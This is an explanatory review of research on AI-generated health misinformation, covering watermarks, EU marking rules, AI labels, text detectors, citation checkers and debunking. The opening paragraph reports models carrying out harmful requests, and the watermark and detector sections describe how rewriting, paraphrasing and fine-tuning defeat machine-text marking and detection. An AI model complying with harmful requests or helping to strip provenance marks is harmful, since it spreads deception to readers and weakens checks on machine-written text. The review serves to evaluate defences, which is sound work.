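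In Wan's test, GPT-5 gave health falsehoods lower final ratings than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but fabricated evidence raised both models' ratings for subtle falsehoods by about 1.5 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most cautious of the five models Kanaan and colleagues tested, still carried out 29% of the harmful requests when it rated the notice first and 48% when it did not. None of these studies included the strongest models available in late 2026, whose rates may well be lower.

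### What influences both people and models

Trusted institutions influence both people and AI models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred facts from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This resembles the effect of the BBC's logo on British readers, although the models chose between two sources and the readers judged one message.

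Repetition also affects both models and people. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible source. People find a statement truer when they see it again. Many copies of the same false article could therefore mislead a chatbot that retrieves several of them, even if one author wrote them all.

Scientific references fairly reliably make a claim look more credible to people, but their effect on models depends on the model and on when the citation appears. A journal's prestige made no consistent difference to the models that Khurana and colleagues tested. Academic titles had only a weak effect on models in Schuster's experiment, but people tend to give them more weight. Models respond differently to a user who claims to be a physician, perhaps because developers train them to adapt to the user.

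Saying that many people supported a claim made Omar's models reject it more often, but Schuster's models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Models may recognise the argument from popularity, a textbook fallacy, when it is stated outright, but fail to discount a follower count.

None of these experiments gave models an invented patient's story on its own, so there is no comparable result for testimonials. Models seldom accepted the Reddit myths, which might be because personal anecdotes do little to persuade them or because the myths were familiar.

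The last step, from chatbot to reader, also needs testing. The commentary on Omar's study notes that the study did not examine users' trust, and the trial in which wrong AI explanations misled medical students did not use claims that a model had picked up from a fabricated source. Researchers could show one group a false article with its invented references and another group a chatbot's summary of it, then compare what each group believes. The summary might be less persuasive because it leaves out the supposed evidence, but it might also be more persuasive because readers can't see the signs that the evidence was fake.

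## Do AI labels and provenance signals weaken the effect?

Readers of a machine-written article, unlike chatbot users, often don't know that a machine produced the text. New European rules aim to change that, but telling readers would probably do little to stop health falsehoods. Marks in plain text are easy to lose, and AI labels have mostly lowered trust in accurate health information without making false information less credible.

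### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes how it works. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and picking one according to those odds. Watermarking software uses a secret key and the most recent words to mark some of the candidates as favoured, and makes those more likely to be picked. A detector with the same key can identify and count the favoured words in a text.

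The software can only favor some words over others where several would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called", the next word is almost certain, so there are no alternatives to favor. In Every's 55-word example, eight words had natural alternatives. Seven of them matched the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary text.

Eight words are too few for a reliable test. If each word in ordinary text has a 50% chance of matching, the test would wrongly flag about one human text in 28 (9/256), because seven or more of the eight words would match by chance. A 150-word text with the same share of replaceable words would have about 22 of them, and 19 or more would match by chance in only about one text in 2,300. Real detectors will have different error rates, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has not published its exact settings.

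Short texts are therefore a weak point. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on marking set a threshold for very short texts at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The forum posts in the dysomeria experiments by Betsch and colleagues were about 55 words long, so a fake testimonial could easily fall below the threshold.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced watermarks for new Claude models. According to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026), the method builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since 2024.

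A Claude watermark shows that Claude processed a text, but not necessarily that Claude wrote it, as Waters (2026) explains in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*. A doctor who uses Claude to translate a leaflet could produce the same kind of mark as someone who uses it to invent a clinical trial. Most readers also can't check for the mark, because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

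### Signed records and plain text

A signed content record is a statement, attached to a file, about where the file came from. The software that creates the file records how it did so, calculates a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file, its contents no longer match the fingerprint.

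A signed record is stronger evidence than a watermark because forging a signature requires the signer's private key, while a watermark only shows that a pattern is unlikely to be chance. But the record is attached to the file, and plain text has nowhere to store it, as Free Press Journal points out. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore signs media files and watermarks text.

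| What happens to the text | Watermark | Signed record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies it into a post | Usually survives | Lost |
| Someone rewrites it heavily | Weakens or disappears | Lost, or no longer matches |
| It comes from a model that adds no marks | Never present | Never present |

Rewriting removes a watermark by replacing the words that carried the pattern. Raschka notes that rephrasing the text with a second model that has no watermark would do this, though it could make the text worse. He also notes that watermarking is applied while a model is writing and requires no retraining. Anyone who runs a downloadable model therefore decides whether its output is watermarked.

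Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are more useful for identifying text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin than for catching a determined propagandist.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the timetable in July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older systems had until 2 December. Both dates have passed. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

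Search Engine Journal reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have joined Anthropic in signing the code's section on marking and detection. OpenAI had earlier dropped plans for its own watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if its output were watermarked. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking output from new models as soon as they launch in the EU.

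These marks are invisible to readers. People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell readers, but it has large gaps. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty generally covers text only if it is published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Cobalt adds that content in circulation before 2 August needs no mark.

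A hospital could therefore publish a carefully reviewed AI-written leaflet without a label. An anonymous website selling a false cure would have to label its articles if the rule covered them, but it has little reason to comply. Platforms could use the invisible marks to add visible labels, but only to text that still has a mark.

### A label that people believed

The best evidence on whether labels reduce persuasion comes from politics. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message supporting one of four policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the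 message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and it rose by 9.74 points on average. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed the label, but the group's support rose about as much as that of readers who saw no label (0.11 points more, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the average shift. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it.

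An AI label may make a message slightly less persuasive than a label naming a human expert. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among older people, the gap was 3.13 points and statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label matters more for policy, because human-written text would normally appear without one.

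The label may have been unusually weak because "expert AI model" praises the AI as well as disclosing that it wrote the message. A plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more. In the group without a label, 31% already thought that AI had written the message, which would also make the label's effect harder to detect.

Gallegos and colleagues asked for evidence and expert endorsements, both of which fabricated health articles imitate. They suggest that people may find this style credible whoever wrote it. An AI label might do more harm to the credibility of a more personal message, but the experiment didn't include such a message.

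### Labels on false health posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that an AI label made false health posts more credible. In spring 2024, 433 people in China read eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, on topics such as eye disease and cancer risks from food. GPT-4 wrote all eight posts, four accurate and four false. The survey software randomly showed each post with or without a red notice that read, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Readers rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

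The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points. Lin and Zhang don't state in their description how much it raised the credibility of false posts, but their regression results seem to imply about 0.7 points. That would be a very large effect for one line of text, and more than three times the effect on accurate posts.

Their explanation is that people see machines as objective, which helps a false post that appears factual, and as cold, which could hurt an accurate post that depends on good explanation. People with more negative attitudes to AI penalised accurate posts more. Among these people, the label helped false posts less on the food topics, but not detectably less on the disease topics.

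A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their judgement. Lin and Zhang used a pilot test to choose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the label seems to have moved both kinds towards the middle of the scale. If uncertainty caused this, the same label should lower the credibility of a false post that people initially find convincing. The study couldn't test that because it excluded false posts that scored above 2.5.

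The participants also knew that some of the posts were wrong, and most would have seen a mixture of labelled and unlabelled ones, so they may have looked for a meaning in the label that they wouldn't while scrolling. With only four false posts, the size of the effect could also depend on the particular texts.

An earlier Chinese experiment found almost no effect. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels* (2024), Li and Yang showed 800 people accurate and false health news and food advertisements. Half saw a yellow warning sign reading "Content generated by AI" on every item, and the rest saw no labels. On a scale from 1 to 7, the perceived accuracy of false news averaged 4.640 with the label and 4.638 without it. The label made no significant difference to credibility either.

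People were slightly more willing to share false news with the label than without it (4.48 versus 4.25) and slightly less willing to share accurate news (5.23 versus 5.39). The label's effect differed significantly between accurate and false news, but the increase for false news was not significant on its own.

Li and Yang call the study randomised, but they recruited everyone in the label group before recruiting the other group. The two groups could therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the label. Li and Yang also did not check whether people noticed the label, so inattention could partly explain the result.

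### Labels on accurate health information

Labels have lowered trust more consistently when the information was accurate. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in December 2024. The topics included antibiotics and melanoma. The researchers assigned people to one of five conditions:

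- no mention of AI
- a statement that the CDC had not used AI
- a label saying that AI had edited the message
- a label saying that AI had generated it
- a notice after all four messages that the CDC had used AI without disclosing it

As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had not used AI for any of the messages, so differences between the groups came from what people were told. An AI label shown with the message lowered its credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Whether the label said "edited" or "generated" made no detectable difference. Denying the use of AI did not make the message more credible than not mentioning AI.

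The label also reduced learning, though less than the abstract suggests. Long and colleagues report that people retained 17% less information, but this figure seems to come from a regression coefficient of −0.19, which means 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Since people answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, the drop is roughly three percentage points.

Trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower when people learned about the AI afterwards than when the label appeared from the start. But they had already rated the messages before they were told, so the experiment can't show whether late disclosure would make them reconsider what they had read.

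Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the label from that of the text. Their 142 participants read answers to health questions written by either health professionals or GPT-4. Each person saw some answers labelled as a human professional's and others labelled as AI, regardless of who wrote them. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the answer | Labelled "human professional" | Labelled "AI" |
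| --- | --- | --- |
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by about 0.22 points overall, while answers actually written by GPT-4 scored only 0.08 points higher than the others. Participants most trusted GPT-4 answers that were falsely credited to a professional. However, every answer had a label, so part of the label gap may reflect greater trust in human professionals rather than distrust of AI. Landrum and colleagues' experiment with a human nurse and ChatGPT has the same limitation.

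Labeling machine-written text as AI-generated doesn't always cancel out its appeal. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generged messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) had 142 young adults rate anti-vaping messages from 1 to 5. Accurate source labels lowered the average rating of AI messages from 4.31 to 4.23 and raised that of human-written tweets from 4.18 to 4.21, which narrowed the AI messages' lead from 0.13 to 0.02 points. The study used Bloom, an early model, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

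### Why the results differ

The results depend heavily on which outcome each study measured. The table compares the main experiments in points on each study's own scale.

| Experiment | Text | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | No label | Support for the policy (0 to 100) | +0.1, not significant |
| Long and colleagues | Accurate CDC messages | No AI label before rating | Message credibility (1 to 7) | −0.18 |
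| Sun and colleagues | Reviewed health answers | "Human professional" label | Trust (1 to 5) | −0.22 |
| Lin and Zhang | Accurate health posts | No label | Credibility (1 to 5) | −0.21 |
| Lin and Zhang | False health posts | No label | Credibility (1 to 5) | About +0.7 (inferred) |
| Li and Yang | False health news | No label | Perceived accuracy (1 to 7) | 0.00 |

Only Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, and they found no effect from AI labels. The experiments that found lower trust asked people to judge a message or its source. As with scientific references, a cue can change how credible a text looks without changing belief much. But Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, so differences in what the studies measured can't fully explain their conflicting results.

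The topic may explain some of the rest, since people may hold medical advice to a higher standard than an argument about college sport. Readers also already trust medical professionals, so an AI label may remind them that the advice didn't come from one.

The wording of a label matters too. "Detected as being generated by AI" sounds like a warning, while "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. Long and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label lowered trust in headlines, mainly because readers assumed that AI had done everything. Trust did not drop when readers were told that AI had only helped, for example by improving clarity. Long and colleagues changed only one word, from "generated" to "edited", which was apparently too subtle to have the same effect.

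Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers' favourable view of AI could explain why their results differ from Western ones. It can't explain why their results also differ from Li and Yang's, because both studies recruited Chinese participants through the same survey platform at about the same time. The two studies more likely differ because each of Li and Yang's participants saw labels on everything or on nothing, so they couldn't compare labelled items with unlabelled ones. Li and Yang's false news also started near the middle of the scale, where a label that mainly creates uncertainty would have little effect.

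No experiment has tested an AI label on a false health article while measuring belief in the claim before and after, so it is hard to say whether the increase Lin and Zhang found would lead anyone to accept a falsehood. A label seems unlikely to protect people much, and the evidence that it makes matters worse comes mainly from one experiment.

### Who wrote it and whether it is true

An AI label indicates whether a machine wrote the text, but not whether the studies it cites or the patients it quotes exist. If a chatbot wrote two articles about a vitamin, one accurately describing a real trial and the other citing a made-up journal, both would get the same label. If a person invented a doctor's recommendation and wrote it up without AI, the text would get no label.

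An AI label helps readers judge an article's accuracy only if language models write a different share of false articles than of accurate ones. If they write half of the false articles and half of the accurate ones, and every machine-written article has a label, then labeled articles are as likely to be true as unlabeled ones.

Labels could even mislead readers if honest publishers comply more often than dishonest ones. Suppose honest publishers label 80% of their machine-written articles and dishonest ones label 20%. If models still write half of the accurate articles and half of the false ones, 40% of accurate articles and 10% of false ones would carry a label. Readers who treated the label as a warning would then distrust accurate articles more often than false ones. They might also trust unlabelled falsehoods more, as Li and Yang say can happen when only some misinformation carries a warning.

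Labels may be more useful for testimonials. A machine can't be ill, so an "AI-generated" label on a first-person account of being cured is a good reason to ask whether the patient exists. Labelling stories as AI-written made them less persuasive in Chu and Liu's experiments, so a label might also weaken a fake testimonial. But a real patient might use a chatbot to tidy up or translate a true story, which could then carry the same invisible mark as a fake one.

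## Do detectors, reference checks and corrections help?

Correcting the content of a false article reduces its influence, but in the most relevant experiment a short correction removed less than half of the effect. Detectors now recognise most ordinary machine-written text, but they don't check whether it is true. Reference checkers catch many invented citations, but most also flag a lot of real ones, and no tool can reliably determine whether a real study supports a claim.

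### How accurate detectors are

A detector uses only the words of a text to estimate whether a machine wrote it, so it doesn't need a watermark. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to produce likely words. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine text to tell the two apart.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and on machine-written passages of similar length and content. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The table shows results for Pangram and GPTZero, which both tests included. The ranges cover the four models that Jabarian and Imas used to generate the machine-written passages.

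| Text | Human text Pangram flagged | Machine text Pangram missed | Human text GPTZero flagged | Machine text GPTZero missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1–13% |
| 500 words, plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 500 words of science, imitating an author | 0% | 25% | 0% | 24% |

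Both detectors did well except in the last row, where they missed about a quarter of the text written by a model that had samples of a scientist's writing to imitate. A fake health article that copies the style of a research paper might also escape detection, though nobody has tested that directly.

The figures for reviews probably make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off score to get the best results on the same texts they used to test it. Epoch AI used the detectors' default settings. Neither test included health misinformation.

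Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of detector. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, an older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% of human-written Amazon reviews and 78% of human-written news articles as machine-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found similar problems with free detectors on 50-word texts. One caught only 32% of machine-written texts, compared with 72% of longer ones, and another wrongly flagged 61% of human-written texts. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) also found that detection improved with text length, but it hardly differed between social media platforms.

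Rewording machine-written text can make detectors much less accurate. After Jabarian and Imas ran the machine text through an automated rewriting tool, GPTZero missed about half of it or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), three commercial detectors scored between 94% and 99.7% on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek, but did notably worse after it was paraphrased.

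### Short posts about COVID-19 and other disputes

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested detectors on tweets about 11 controversial topics, including COVID-19. In each test, people wrote half of the tweets and a model wrote the other half, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPTZero's accuracy was about 94.5% when GPT-4o wrote its tweets from a description of a topic and opinion, but fell to about 50% when the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on real tweets.

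A detector trained on the customised model's output did better, at 72%, but a platform would rarely have such examples. People also did poorly in a separate test, where the 250 participants were right 61% of the time about ordinary GPT-4o tweets and 54% about customised ones. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, which also included human text that AI had edited, people identified the kind of text correctly only 19% of the time.

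Like watermarks, detectors are therefore most useful against people who make little effort to hide their use of AI. A high score on ordinary chatbot output doesn't show how a detector would do against an organised campaign.

### What a flag means

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if machine-written posts are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 475 of the 500 machine-written posts and 190 of the 9,500 human ones, so

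475 / (475 + 190) = 71%

of the flagged posts are machine-written. The other 29% come from people. If machines wrote only 1% of the posts, the share would fall to 32%, with the same detector.

Dawkins and colleagues point out that detectors may flag human writing as machine-written more often for some demographic groups or levels of language skill. A real patient who describes an illness in a second language could therefore be more likely to face a false accusation.

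Like an AI label, a flag doesn't show whether a post is false. All 475 machine-written posts in the example could be accurate vaccine reminders, and deleting them would only remove good information.

Some tools are designed to assess the content instead. *VaxGuard* (2025) used language models to identify machine-written misinformation about COVID-19, flu and HPV vaccines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did best, but performance declined on longer texts. Authorship detectors usually do better on longer texts, which give them more words to measure. But a longer text may also surround a false claim with more true ones, so full-length health articles might be difficult for tools that assess content.

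### Four steps in checking a reference

A full check of a citation asks four questions:

1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Do the authors, journal, year and identifier match it?
3. Has the journal retracted it?
4. Does it support the sentence that cites it?

The invented trial in the *Annals of Hiccup Medicine* fails the first step. A link to a real hiccup paper that never mentions vitamin Q passes the first three steps and fails the last.

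*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sets out the first two steps in checking references for teachers who mark dissertations. The teacher looks up each reference in an index such as PubMed or Crossref, and flags it if the link is dead, the identifier leads nowhere or no record matches the title. This catches most of the references that are completely invented. Comparing the other details can then catch partly invented ones.

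*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 of these mixed references in computing-education papers. Each had a real title but at least some invented authors, so a search for the title alone would not have caught any of them.

### How well the tools work

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

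| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart in this test. RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but more than half of its warnings were wrong. The tools made many of these mistakes because they misread references in PDF files or searched databases that didn't contain the work.

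The test is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. Some of the tools were built for computer science. HalluCiteChecker searches three databases, none of which specialises in medicine, while Hallucinator's sources include PubMed. The tools could easily rank differently on a health article.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better results for their own tool, which searches the web, then scholarly databases, and then uses a language model to compare the details. On 3,356 references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of the 467 bad ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 good ones (5%). GPTZero's reference checker caught 72% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 47% of the good ones. These results need independent testing because the developers could have tuned their tool to their own test.

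General-purpose chatbots were erratic in the same study. GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 good references in one set but 48% of those in the real manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% in the first set and 26% in the second. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They suspect that the models did not always search the web when told to.

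*GhostCite* (2026) found even worse performance. Thirteen language models with access to web search judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references and were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The only model above 50% caught every invalid reference but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

False alarms matter more when most references are real. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz's group, which found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million that it could verify, or roughly one in 24,000. At that rate, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of good references would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each fabrication it found. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Fabrications are presumably far more common in false health articles, so a warning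 there would be more likely to be correct. But an honest leaflet that cites a government report or an old book could also get a warning, because those works may be missing from the databases.

### Whether the study supports the claim

The third step, looking for a retraction, should be fairly easy to automate because journals publish retraction notices, but it is also easy to leave out. Badalova and Mayr mention no retraction check in their comparison of the five tools. The withdrawn rodent study from the experiments on modified food would pass the first two steps.

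The last step is the hardest, because someone has to understand both the claim and the paper. Often the paper only partly supports the claim. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, one AI judge rated 41% of the real papers cited by the model DeepSeek-V4 as fully supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as not supporting it. A second AI judge rated 8% as not supporting it.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is easier with the relevant passage to hand. In *Verifiable by Construction*, models had to quote their sources, and an AI judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims. The judge found that the quotations fully supported between 34% and 79% of the cited claims, depending on the model. It also found that they rarely contradicted a claim or were irrelevant to it.

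Agreement was much lower in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), where two biotechnology students and two AI judges rated 100 answers about biomedical claims. At least three of the four agreed on only 45% of the answers when rating how well the evidence supported them. The researchers deliberately included many difficult answers, so the figure would be higher for typical ones. Still, if raters disagree this often about hard cases, a simple pass or fail from software will sometimes mislead.

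Chatbots are not reliable at assessing whole articles. *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information* (Schmitz, 2025) tested four chatbots on a hoax genetics paper whose supposed author was named after the cartoon character Yosemite Sam. ChatGPT and Claude identified it as a probable parody, while Copilot said that the study design "appears robust". None of the four pointed out at first that the paper had no reference list. Ten days later, ChatGPT did not repeat its correct assessment. The test used a single article and dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

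### Checking experts and patients

A fabricated expert is harder to check than a fabricated citation, but it can often be done. Many countries publish registers of licensed doctors, and hospitals and universities usually list their staff. A reader who searched a register for Dr Orla Finch, the invented cardiologist, could find that no doctor by that name is licensed.

A patient's story has no comparable public record. Medical records are private, and many real patients post under false names. A journalist could ask whoever posted a testimonial for documents, but a reader or an automated tool has nothing to look up. Failing to find the patient is therefore not evidence that the story is fake.

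Platforms may find it easier to detect fabricated testimonials in groups than one at a time. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text detection with information about accounts, such as how often they post and whether they act together. For example, twenty recovery stories from accounts that one person opened on the same afternoon would be suspicious, however convincing each story was.

### Warnings and debunking

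*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 American adults. The researchers chose economics as the topic partly to avoid exposing people to harmful health claims. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of "trickle-down economics", the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with several statements, for example that these cuts would help all of society.

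Before reading the article, some people in the first experiment read a warning that AI can be biased and make things up. The warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but had no detectable effect on how much the article influenced them. ChatGPT's short disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed neither.

The second experiment is more relevant to fabricated evidence, because its article contained invented experts, statistics and quotations. One group read a more specific warning, which explained that AI can invent studies and attribute them to fake experts. Another group read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and gave the main criticisms of the theory. A third group read both. Two of the effects below come from the paper, and the other two are inferred from its test statistics.

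| Comparison | Change in agreement (d) |
| --- | --- |
| Misleading article instead of a neutral one | +0.85 |
| Adding the warning | −0.25, not significant |
| Adding the debunking | −0.36 |
| Adding both | −0.65 |

The debunking removed about two-fifths of the article's effect, and the combination removed about three-quarters. The researchers conclude that the combination eliminated the effect, but an estimated gap of about 0.2 remained, and the experiment was too small to show whether it was real.

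It is also too early to say that debunking works better than a warning. Debunking had a significant effect and the warning did not, but the difference between them could easily be chance. A longer debunking might have worked better, since this one didn't answer each of the article's seven arguments. The researchers cite a meta-analysis in which corrections reduced belief in misinformation by 0.82 on average.

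The warning may have failed because it gave people a reason to doubt without telling them what was wrong. Someone who knows little about tax policy can distrust AI and still find an argument about it convincing. The same would apply to most readers of a false article about a drug. The critical-thinking task O'Brien and colleagues tested lowered belief, but it seemed to make people more sceptical in general.

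Warnings about AI would probably do even less outside the laboratory, because these participants also saw ChatGPT's name on the article.

### Exposing a lack of expertise

Another approach is to discredit the person making the claim. *Discrediting Health Disinformation Sources* (Swire-Thompson, Kilgallen and colleagues, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on this approach with 1,568 people. In the first two, participants read about Dr Sarah Smith, a fictional cancer researcher with degrees from Harvard and Berkeley. Some then learned that her degrees were in English literature and anthropology, and that she had never published in an academic journal. Others read corrections of several false claims she had made.

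Revealing her low expertise reduced belief in her claims at least as much as the corrections did, and damaged her credibility more. However, the corrections dealt with different claims from the ones participants later rated. The experiments therefore show that exposing an unqualified expert can reduce belief in claims nobody has debunked yet, which is useful when a language model can produce new claims faster than fact-checkers can answer them. They don't show that exposing the expert works as well as debunking the claim itself.

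The third experiment used a fictional vaccine researcher and included both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Swire-Thompson and colleagues call exposing the researcher's low expertise the most effective intervention. It reduced belief more than revealing a financial conflict of interest, but its advantage over correcting other claims could be due to chance. A week later, it was the only intervention with a detectable effect on belief, and only among vaccinated people. The interventions no longer differed reliably from one another by then, so this is weak evidence that its effect lasts longer.

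Other ways of discrediting a source can also work. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, found that people relied less on misinformation about fictional events after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record of accuracy. But these methods need a source with a past to expose, which a newly invented doctor doesn't have, and a qualified doctor who makes false claims still has real credentials.

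### Telling readers that the evidence is invented

No published experiment seems to have told readers that a particular study, expert or patient in a false health article doesn't exist. The economics experiment came closest, but its debunking told readers only that the evidence was largely incorrect, not that the professor whose research they had read about was made up.

Exposing a fake citation might achieve little if readers forget the citation but keep the claim, just as Green and Donahue's participants were still influenced by a story after learning it was false. Or it might do more than a normal correction, because a writer who invents one trial could have invented everything else. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found some support for the second possibility, since damaging a source's credibility also reduced belief in its other claims.

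In a direct test, all participants would read the same false article, with an invented trial and an invented patient. Researchers would then tell one group that the trial doesn't exist, another that the patient doesn't exist, a third why the claim is false, and a fourth nothing. They should also include an accurate article that cites a real trial, to find out whether exposing fakes makes people distrust genuine evidence.
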